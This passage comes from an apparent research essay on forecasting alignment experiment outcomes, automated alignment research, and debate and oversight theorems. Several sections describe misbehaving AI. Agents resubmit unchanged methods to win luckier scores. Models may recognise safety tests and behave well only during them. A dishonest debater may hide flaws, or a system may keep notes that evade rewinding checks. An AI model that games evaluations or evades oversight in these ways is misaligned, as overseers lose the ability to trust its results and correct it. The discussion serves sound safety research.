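- 90% that a filter will stop the cheating, and it doesn't: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

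The average is about 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, because one confident mistake outweighed two good forecasts. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who thinks a claim is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 from saying 100%.

The other measure, AUROC, depends only on how the forecast probabilities are ranked. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the failure became more common got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

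Chen and colleagues asked 17 frontier models with no special training for forecasts, and the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. They then built a system in which an AI agent reads the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly the data pushes a model toward misbehaviour. A simple formula, fitted to the outcomes of earlier training runs, combines these ratings with how common the failure usually is and how prone the model already was to it. The failure became more common in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who knew this rate and always answered 22% would get a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.172.

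| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Always answers 22% | 0.50 | 0.172 |
| Open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four pieces of information | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Fitted formula, given the same information | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Given the same information, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases nearly as well as the formula did. But its probabilities were so inaccurate that always answering 22% would have scored better. A laboratory could have used the model to decide which datasets to inspect first, but not to calculate a risk. The formula, which was fitted to past outcomes, largely avoided this problem, and its probabilities were well calibrated.

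The model's activations might improve such forecasts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, but a model that picks the bad option may not misbehave in conversation. They also used the system to find harmful examples in training data. Removing these examples often reduced misbehaviour on the multiple-choice questions, but they couldn't show a clear benefit in longer, open-ended conversations.

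### What past experiments leave out

Journals and conferences prefer positive results, so most papers report that their proposed method beats the alternatives. A system could therefore do well on published comparisons by learning to spot the proposed method. Wen and colleagues tested for the simplest version of this, a preference for newer ideas, and found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea won. Its accuracy was lower on unpublished projects (64%) than on published ones (77%), but the drop may be due to chance or to the subject, since the unpublished projects were all about ways of prompting language models.

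The same bias would affect a Scientist AI predictor. It could assign a low probability to a paper's claims, but it would have no record of the failed experiments that nobody wrote up. If ten teams try a defence against deceptive models and only the one that succeeds publishes, the predictor will have to guess how many others tried and failed.

Past experiments also tend to resemble one another. *MLE-World* (2026) trained a model to predict the outcomes of machine-learning programs and found that many of their scores could be predicted just from statistics about the task. The model beat that baseline, but a test without one could have made a forecaster that only recognised familiar tasks look good. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicted how well fine-tuning would work across more than 1,300 training runs, all on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That could be very useful to someone fine-tuning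 that model again, but it is weak evidence about other models.

Some outcomes may be unpredictable even in principle. Ye and colleagues report that some of their datasets didn't produce the same side effect when they repeated the training. This randomness sets a *noise ceiling*, the best accuracy that any predictor could reach. They also tried every dataset on five other models. The side effect appeared in all five models 84% of the time when all three AI judges had guessed it, but only 53% of the time when none had. The side effects that are hardest to foresee are thus less consistent across models, which makes it harder to learn about them from past cases.

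The experiments that matter most for alignment involve models more capable than any today, or untried training methods. Chen and colleagues imitated this situation on a small scale by fitting their formula to 12 weaker models and testing it on five stronger ones, with datasets not used in the fitting. The formula still predicted well, but every case involved the same kind of training on about 1,000 examples, and the failures were of types researchers already knew to look for.

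Emergent misalignment was not a known type of failure before 2025. Evans says he knows of no theory or argument that predicted it, and a formula fitted to earlier experiments would have had no examples of it in its data. Chen and colleagues suggest testing for this weakness by leaving some types of failure out of the forecaster's training data entirely, then checking whether it still flags datasets that cause them.

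## How much of alignment research waits for experimental results?

Even a predictor that forecast every experiment correctly would save researchers only the work of getting the results. In a hypothetical project to test whether a new training method stops a model from deceiving its users, a forecast would help much more with some steps than with others.

| Step | In this project | What a reliable forecast would save |
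|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Deciding to work on deception rather than flattery | Little, though it could show which methods look promising |
| Designing the test | Inventing situations that tempt a model to deceive | Little, since someone has to define a result before anyone can forecast it |
| Writing code | Building the training and testing programs | The code for experiments the team skips |
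| Running it | Training the model with and without the method | The computing and the wait |
| Interpreting the result | Checking that deception really fell and the test isn't broken | The analysis of skipped experiments |
| Arguing what it shows about more capable systems | Deciding whether the method would work on a model that can recognise the test | Nothing directly |

### Where the time goes

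There seems to be no published record of how many hours alignment researchers spend on each step of their work. The closest thing to a standard list of tasks is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a US database that breaks jobs down into tasks. Epoch AI's list sorts more than 60 AI research tasks under six headings (decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate) and rates how far AI has automated each one, but it doesn't estimate how long the tasks take.

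OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies the same headings to the output of the company's coding agents. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were also doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the word fragments that models produce, which is little guide to how people spent their time. A researcher could spend a week choosing a direction without using an agent.

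Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, but gives no measurement. It also says that writing code, running experiments and producing results now take almost no human time, though they still take computing. These accounts come from AI companies describing their own research, most of which is not about alignment. For alignment in particular, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field is short of people, because it has far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them.

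### The most a predictor could speed things up

Say a project takes one unit of time, and a share p of the work can go s times faster. That share now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. A project would go twice as fast if a predictor made half the work instantaneous, but only 1.25 times as fast if it did so for a fifth of the work.

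| Share of the work affected | That share goes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much of the work AI already speeds up. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. An overall speed-up of four is possible only if AI has sped up at least three quarters of the work. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

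When AI speeds up one step of a project, the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a ten-week project consists of two weeks of choosing and designing, four of coding, two of running experiments, and two of interpreting and arguing. Eliminating the experiment runs would make the project 1.25 times as fast. If agents first cut the coding to two days, the project takes 6.4 weeks, and eliminating the runs would make it 1.45 times as fast. So a predictor becomes more valuable as coding gets faster. But the four weeks of choosing, designing, interpreting and arguing have grown from 40% of the project to more than 60%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck.

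The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, but researchers often write up one project while another's experiments are running. For them, a predictor might give an answer two weeks sooner but save hardly any working time.

### Screening a hundred methods

A more realistic use for a predictor is to choose which experiments to run. Suppose a team has 100 candidate methods for reducing deception, of which 10 work, and its predictor is right 77% of the time, both for methods that work and for those that don't. A fine-tuned model reached that accuracy on pairs of published research ideas, though it might do worse on a list made up mostly of failures.

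- Of the 10 methods that work, the predictor flags 7.7 and misses 2.3.
- Of the 90 that don't work, it wrongly flags 20.7.
- The team tests the 28.4 flagged methods, and 27% of them work, compared with 10% of the original list.

The team saves about 72 experiments and misses about two of the ten working methods, without finding out which two. They may well be the most original of the ten if the predictor has learned to favour methods that resemble past successes.

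Screening helps the team find working methods faster only if coding, running and analysing each candidate takes up more than about 32% of its effort. If that work takes half the effort, screening cuts the total to 64% of what it was, and the team still finds 77% of the working methods, so it finds them 1.2 times as fast. If it takes only a fifth, the total falls to 86%, and the team finds working methods more slowly than if it had tested everything. The break-even point rises to about 59% if the predictor is right 64% of the time, as the same fine-tuned model was on unpublished projects.

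This calculation assumes a fixed list of candidates and a team that wants every method that works. A team that needs only one good method would lose little by missing the other two. If new ideas are easy to generate, the team could screen about 350 candidates, run its usual 100 experiments on the flagged ones, and find about 27 working methods instead of 10.

### When the target is a number

For some alignment problems, experiments already take so little time and compute that a predictor would add little. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and obedience to smuggled instructions. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, and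 tested them by training a small model for about half an hour on one GPU and scoring it on three to five benchmarks. A predictor that made 72 of these runs unnecessary would save a day and a half on a single GPU.

The agents' top-ranked methods reduced all ten failures on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

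That comparison favours the agents. The researchers had one attempt each and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 that were scored, so its result was probably partly due to luck. The team excluded 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, including 26 that an agent had resubmitted unchanged to try for a luckier score.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also gave some agents a researcher's idea to start from, and those agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This suggests that once someone has defined a failure and chosen how to measure it, current agents can find good methods without much guidance. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because both groups had read the same human-written literature.

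Choosing the measurements still mattered a lot. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. No benchmark exists for failures that nobody has noticed yet.

An earlier project had a similar division of labour, with people choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules. The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the score was the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full potential that a method recovered. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. Agents then reached 97% in five more days, with 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

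A predictor would be much more useful where experiments are slow. Some failures may appear only when an agent works on a task for days, and researchers might need many such runs to observe them reliably. Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. They suggest training forecasters to predict whether a method will work before anyone tests it. But forecasters learn from past results, and the most expensive experiments will have few.

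### When nobody has defined success

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions that had no score to optimize. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the agents' attempts. One question, about how language models adopt personas and how well people can control them, is close to alignment. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was trained for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate computing credits for experiments.

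The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for problems such as a bug in the agent software. Of the 11 project collaborators who answered the question beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgment. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours based on small tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later did, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research.

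A calibrated predictor might have helped with the hasty rejections. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a small test would detect the effect 30% of the time if the idea is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. The test finds nothing. The probability that the idea is right is now

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42

An agent that saw this number would have a good reason to run a larger test before giving up, but it couldn't tell from the number whether the idea was interesting enough to be worth one.

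Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the attempts, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to try newer models, which may do better.

This kind of judgment seems to be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the suggestion of the best model from November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and that of a model from April 2026 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the increase is more informative than either percentage.

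People also still step in during more routine work. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of its agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI didn't say what the interventions were for. Some may have supplied a missing password and others may have fixed a failing approach, so the figure can't show which step is hardest to automate.

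### Do the decisive gaps lie outside experiments?

Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is empirical, and that automating it would help automate the rest, which is conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI systems, how behaviour learned on one kind of task carries over to another, and how to tell when a model is scheming. Better answers to those questions would give people more reason to trust an AI system's work on problems they can't check. On this view, a predictor that only speeds up experiments might contribute far more than you would expect from the share of research time that experiments take up.

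The best statement of the opposite view is *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. They imagine a series of AI systems, each helping assess whether its successor is safe to deploy. Somebody has to turn the research into an overall probability that the successor isn't scheming. That requires judging how well the available measurements stand in for alignment, whether the research has been thorough enough, and how to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw.

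The last of these can go badly wrong even when every experiment is sound. Suppose a laboratory runs five tests, each of which misses 20% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, about 0.03% of dangerous models (0.2⁵) will pass all five. But if 5% of dangerous models can recognise all five tests and behave well during them, at least 5% will pass all five, more than 150 times as many, even if each test on its own still misses only 20%.

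The four researchers expect automation to make such mistakes harder to find. Agents built from the same model will tend to share blind spots, and agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the errors that human reviewers overlook. In most sciences, later work exposes these errors, but in alignment research an error might go unnoticed until a dangerous system is deployed.

Both sides want to train AI systems on research that people can check and then use them on research that people can't. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that experiments can show when this works. The four researchers reply that nobody can directly measure performance on research that people can't check, so someone has to predict how well the training carries over. The 2026 results fit either view. The agents did well where people had already decided what to measure and badly where they hadn't, but that gap could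 last or could be the next one that models close.

A Bayesian predictor could in principle avoid the mistake with the five tests, because it would weigh all the results together and allow for a shared flaw. It would still need some basis for the 5%. Experiments could supply part of that basis, since a laboratory could train models to recognise tests and count how many of the five each model fools. Someone would then have to judge whether a model trained to do this resembles one that learned to do it without anyone noticing.

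## What can a predictor say about mathematical claims that nobody has proved?

An alignment researcher might ask a predictor about a mathematical claim, such as the earlier one that an honest AI system with limited computing time can always win a certain kind of debate. A probability for a claim like this is harder to interpret than one for a claim about a cheating rate.

Nobody has computed the 10²⁴th decimal digit of π, so a sensible person would give a probability of 10% to the claim that it is a 7. But the definition of π already fixes the digit. An ideal Bayesian gives a probability of 1 to everything that follows logically from its assumptions and 0 to everything they rule out, so it would give this claim either 0 or 1, even before it had any data. The 10% reflects a calculation that nobody has done, and no measurement of the world would improve on it. Similarly, a predictor that gives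 80% to a true but unproved theorem is 20 points short of certainty because of limited computation, not missing data.

Bengio and colleagues accept that their predictor will fall short of the ideal in this way. They point out that settling a deducible claim, including one about the posterior itself, can take a lot of computing, and they don't assume the predictor would manage it. They expect this *computational uncertainty* to shrink with more computing power but leave measuring it to future work.

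The predictor can use more computing power on a conjecture by having the Explainer propose a proof sketch as a latent claim. Suppose the predictor initially gives a conjecture a probability of 60%. The Explainer then proposes three intermediate results that together would prove it, and the predictor gives them 95%, 90% and 80%. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68%. If the sketch fails, the predictor gives the conjecture a 40% chance of still being true. The conjecture's new probability is therefore 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.4, or about 81%, an increase of 21 points without any new data.

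### A market in unproved claims

If the only ideal answers are 0 and 1, researchers need another standard for judging an answer like 81%. The best-known proposal is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They summarise it in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

"Logical Induction" describes a market with a stock for every mathematical sentence, worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a reasoner posts a price for every stock, and a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Computer programs trade at these prices while a theorem prover confirms one sentence after another. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no fast trading program that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

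Suppose that for each digit of π, traders can buy or sell a share at 30 cents that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A trader could sell one share for every digit. About one in ten would pay out, so the trader would owe 10 cents a share on average and keep 20. There are infinitely many digits, so the profits would have no limit. To prevent this, the prices have to settle near 10 cents, unless a fast program can work out the digits ahead of the market.

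A logical inductor's price for any provable sentence approaches $1 in the limit, and its price for any refutable sentence approaches zero. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, their prices also approach $1, even if the theorem prover has not reached them yet. Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted, so a market that paid out only on proofs would never pay anyone for them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction handles these sentences. The inductor checks each trader's budget against every combination of truth values consistent with what has been proved so far, so the prices of a sentence and its negation should add up to $1 even if neither ever pays out.

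None of this helps much with a single conjecture. A trader who buys one share of a true conjecture at 5 cents can make at most 95 cents, and the definition excludes only unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on a finite number of days, so a market could price a true conjecture at 1 cent for its first billion days and still qualify. Their algorithm is also far too slow to use. Logical induction therefore describes good long-run probabilities for mathematics, but it doesn't guarantee a good answer to a question about debate that we ask today.

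### Expecting no more Fermat primes

Mathematicians often estimate whether an unproved claim is true by treating numbers as if they were random. The Fermat numbers have the form Fₙ = 2^(2ⁿ) + 1. The first five, F₀ to F₄, are the primes 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. Nobody knows whether there are any other Fermat primes.

Among numbers close to a large number N, about one in ln N is prime. If Fermat numbers were like randomly chosen numbers of the same size, the chance that Fₙ is prime would be about 1.44/2ⁿ. Adding up the chances from F₅ onward gives the expected number of further Fermat primes:

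1.44 × (1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + …) = 1.44/16 ≈ 0.09

Mathematicians have since shown that F₅ to F₃₂ are all composite. The chances of being prime for F₃₃ onward add up to 1.44/2³², or about 3 in 10 billion.

This calculation uses only the size of the numbers, but their structure can also matter a lot. The numbers 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 are almost exactly the same size, so the calculation also predicts 0.09 primes among them from n = 5 onward. But each one is a difference of two squares and splits into two smaller factors, so none is prime.

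For Fermat numbers, structure moves the estimate in the opposite direction. Every factor of F₃₃ is one more than a multiple of 2³⁵, so F₃₃ has no prime factor below about 34 billion. A number without small factors is more likely to be prime, and the standard correction makes F₃₃ about 43 times as likely to be prime as a random number of its size. This raises the expected number of primes from F₃₃ onward to about 15 in a billion. Before anyone had factored F₅, the same correction would have raised the original estimate from 0.09 to about 0.9, so the simple estimate would have been ten times too low. Now that F₅ to F₃₂ are known to be composite, both versions make another Fermat prime very unlikely.

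Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to turn this style of reasoning into a general method. They treat two quantities as unrelated until someone gives an argument that they are related. A *heuristic estimator* would take a mathematical quantity and a set of such arguments and return an estimate, which further arguments could raise or lower. The main problem they leave open is whether any estimator can accept all the arguments that seem valid without also accepting spurious ones.

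Later work has added requirements without solving that problem. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For example, if a predictor's probabilities for a certain kind of conjecture usually fall by ten points after it examines a proof sketch, it should start ten points lower. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), mentions Erdős and Ulam's 1971 heuristic argument that Fermat's last theorem is true. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, but one success is weak evidence that heuristic arguments are reliable.

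Heuristics for primes work as well as they do because mathematicians know how common primes are and have checked the random model against billions of cases. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often an honest debater wins under randomly chosen rules, so for conjectures about alignment schemes, a predictor would have to rely more on proof sketches and proved results about similar schemes.

### What researchers have proved about debate

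Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer themselves. Suppose an AI system claims that 1,048,576 numbers add up to a certain total. A judge who can't add them all up asks for the total of each half. If the overall total is wrong, either the two half totals don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is also wrong, and an opposing AI system points to a wrong one. They then split that half in two and repeat the process. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks it against the list.

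Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, with ideal debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it took an astronomically long time. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which matters because of the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

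Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so both know that one of the claims about the ranges is false. But the honest debater can't tell the judge which one, because no known method could factor a number that large in a reasonable time.

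*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the opponent's task. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability instead of finding the false one. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and claims it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. The prover is rewarded only if it is right about the direction of the error, and the reward grows with the size of the error.

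If the dishonest prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges, the estimator can assign a 90% probability to each claim that a range contains no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a range without one, where the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the estimator will be off by about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't find.

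Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, avoid losing to a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power than the prover. The estimator's computing needs stay this low only if the prover splits each claim into a few parts, because each additional part multiplies the estimator's work by roughly eight.

They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only with an argument that is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies find this, a sixth of all the studies would have to be flawed to remove the majority. A proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable. If exactly one step is always wrong, and each is equally likely to be the one, then each step has only a 1% chance of being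 wrong but the proof is certain to fail. A true claim whose only arguments are this unstable would lose the debate, which they accept because the judge can't tell such an argument from a false one.

The claim that an honest debater with limited computing time can always win is too strong. A proved version would have to name the protocol, replace "always" with "on average", and require stable arguments when the honest debater is the prover. A researcher who asked a predictor about the unqualified claim might get a low probability only because it left out these conditions.

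The published theorem also corrects an earlier preprint, which defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities, making its main theorem false. Three of its authors found and fixed the error. A Scientist AI pipeline that accepted every published proof would have stored the false theorem as a fact. It would be safer to store a new proof as a communication act until software or several experts have checked it. Until then, a predictor could usefully estimate how likely the proof is to be correct.

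### From the theorem to a trained model

Even a correct theorem about debate doesn't show that debate will make a real AI system honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat training as a game in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds its best response. If the prover has chosen the best strategy under these rules, the two strategies form a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. They prove that in every outcome close enough to such an equilibrium, the prover's answers are correct with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε depends on how often the other conditions fail. If ε is 1%, that probability is above 95%.

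Those conditions require that, on nearly all questions, the prover can answer every subclaim its argument needs and the argument is stable. The judgment at the end of the debate also has to be correct, and training has to come close to the equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend standard training methods that converge to such equilibria, but their theorem doesn't show that a large language model trained this way would converge to one.

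They suggest that developers use the prover's average reward to check whether training has worked. If the prover can't find stable arguments made of subclaims it can answer, that reward should fall below a known threshold. But this check depends on the estimator being close to its best. A poorly trained estimator might lose to a dishonest prover, and the prover's high reward would then look like success.

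Suppose a laboratory thinks the theorem has a 99% chance of being correct. It also thinks the conditions on arguments and judgments have a 60% chance of holding for its questions and, if they do, training has a 50% chance of getting close enough to the equilibrium. The chance that the theorem applies to its model is then 0.99 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 29.7%. A perfect check of the proof would raise this only to 30%, while an experiment showing that training gets close enough would raise it to about 59%. The model might be honest even if the theorem doesn't apply, but the laboratory would need other evidence for that.

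Debate theorems typically assume that at least one of the two AI systems argues honestly. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the checker can restore a single AI system to a saved state and ask it something else. The system can't remember the earlier questions, so it can't adapt its lies to them.

The method works for calculations whose result would still be correct if a small share of the intermediate answers were wrong. If a false result would require false answers to more than 10% of the intermediate questions, 100 random checks would miss every false answer less than 0.003% of the time. In a small experiment with an image classifier, the checker typically needed about 76 queries, while running the largest calculation directly took 67 million. But Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if a dishonest system can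 keep notes in storage that the checker doesn't rewind. Engineers would have to inspect the machines to rule that out.

### When software can supply the proof

If software can prove or refute a claim within hours, there is little reason to ask how probable it is. AI systems can now do this for some research problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports results on ten open problems, which an internal version of the company's model Astra produced for about $2,000 in total. The model also wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quartz (2026) reported that none of the ten proofs contained "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing step.

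In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each published result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts.

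About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the proofs nobody had checked in Lean. A predictor could estimate which of these are most likely to be wrong, so that mathematicians could check them first. It would have to account for manuscripts that rely on one another, since a single mistake can affect several of them.

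A Lean proof makes a probability unnecessary only for the exact statement that Lean checked. Someone still has to confirm that this statement matches what people meant. For example, if an AI system proved a theorem about debate in Lean, researchers would have to decide whether the theorem's definition of a stable argument covers the arguments they care about.

Many practical systems for checking computations rely on cryptographic assumptions that nobody has yet proved. Guan and colleagues point to AI-discovered results, still under review, that if correct would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve. They would also lead to a faster attack on a common form of encryption. A laboratory that uses such a checking system to supervise its models needs a probability that the results are correct, because it has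 to decide whether to keep using the system before the reviewers finish.

Researchers could also use OpenAI's manuscripts to test how accurate a predictor's probabilities for unproved claims are. They could take the results that have Lean proofs and ask a predictor trained only on earlier data how likely each one is to be true. They would have to negate some of the claims, because otherwise a predictor that always answered 99% would score very well. The test could also show whether the predictor merely repeats expert opinion, since Infobae reports that mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the answers from OpenAI's model contradicted what experts believed.

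Such a test would include only problems that the model solved. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Those problems may well be different in kind, so a predictor that is well calibrated on the solved problems could still be badly wrong about the unsolved ones, for which people would still need a probability.

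## What does a probability mean when the data cannot decide?

If a conjecture has a proof, a good predictor with enough computing power should give it a probability close to 100%. With enough data, the predictor will usually do the same for a true claim about the world. But when rival hypotheses predict exactly the same data, their relative probabilities depend on the predictor's prior, no matter how much data it gets.

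If a sealed box contains two objects and a scale shows that they weigh 5 kg in total, the objects could weigh 2 and 3 kg or 1 and 4 kg. These two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they give every possible reading the same probability. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) defines a quantity as *identifiable* if it has the same value under all observationally equivalent hypotheses. The total weight is identifiable but the weight of each object isn't, so weighing the box again would only make the estimate of the total more precise.

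### How data can bear on something they don't measure

Let f stand for whatever affects the data D, such as the total weight, and let g stand for whatever makes no further difference to the data once f is fixed. The probability of g given the data is

p(g | D) = ∫ p(g | f, D) p(f | D) df = ∫ p(g | f) p(f | D) df

The first step averages over the possible values of f. The second step replaces p(g | f, D) with p(g | f), which is equal to it by Bayes' rule because p(D | f, g) = p(D | f). The data can change the probability of f, but the link between f and g comes entirely from the prior. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) points out that this is true of any dataset, but that in many practical models f limits the values g can take, so data about f can still be informative about g. For instance, a total of 5 kg rules out a 6 kg object.

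For an alignment example, let f be the claim that a model can recognise safety tests, which a laboratory can check by asking the model to sort test transcripts from real conversations. Let g be the claim that the model would misbehave if it were certain that nobody was testing it. The laboratory assumes that g has a 30% chance of being true if the model can recognise tests and a 4% chance if it can't. If the laboratory starts with a 50% probability for f, the probability of g is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 17%. If the sorting experiments raise the probability of f to 90%, the probability of g rises to about 27%. More sorting experiments can't raise it above 30%. A colleague who had assumed 80% instead of 30% would end up at about 72% after the same experiments.

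Sometimes the data put hard limits on g. Say a company can read only 80% of an AI agent's actions and finds that 2% of those are harmful. The overall share of harmful actions is between 1.6%, if none of the unreadable actions are harmful, and 21.6%, if they all are. Reading more of the same kind of log would make the 2% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow the 20-point gap. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) explains that in cases like this the posterior settles on the range as data accumulate, but its shape within the range can depend on the prior however much data there is.

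### Odds that never move

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the data's probabilities under each. If the hypotheses make the same predictions, that ratio is always 1. An analyst who starts with odds of 7:3, or 70% for the first hypothesis, will still be at 70% after a million observations, and another who starts at 2:8 will still be at 20%.

If each observation were instead twice as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, ten observations would multiply both analysts' odds by 1,024. They would then give the first hypothesis probabilities of 99.96% and 99.6%, so their starting points would hardly matter.

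A posterior is *prior-dominated* if it mainly reflects the prior because the data don't distinguish between the rival hypotheses. The probability alone doesn't show whether this has happened. Florens and Simoni cite a remark by the statistician Dennis Lindley that a lack of identification causes Bayesians no real difficulty, since a proper prior always produces a well-defined posterior. But this also means that a predictor would answer "70%" to a question its data can't settle, just as it would to one about tomorrow's weather.

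### Ten bits of description

The choice of prior therefore matters a lot. Bengio and colleagues want theirs to be broad and neutral, and suggest one that favours causal models with shorter descriptions. In the simplest version, each additional bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior probability. A hypothesis that is ten bits shorter than its only rival is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable, which gives it a probability of 99.9% before any data. If the two hypotheses make the same predictions, no data will change that probability.

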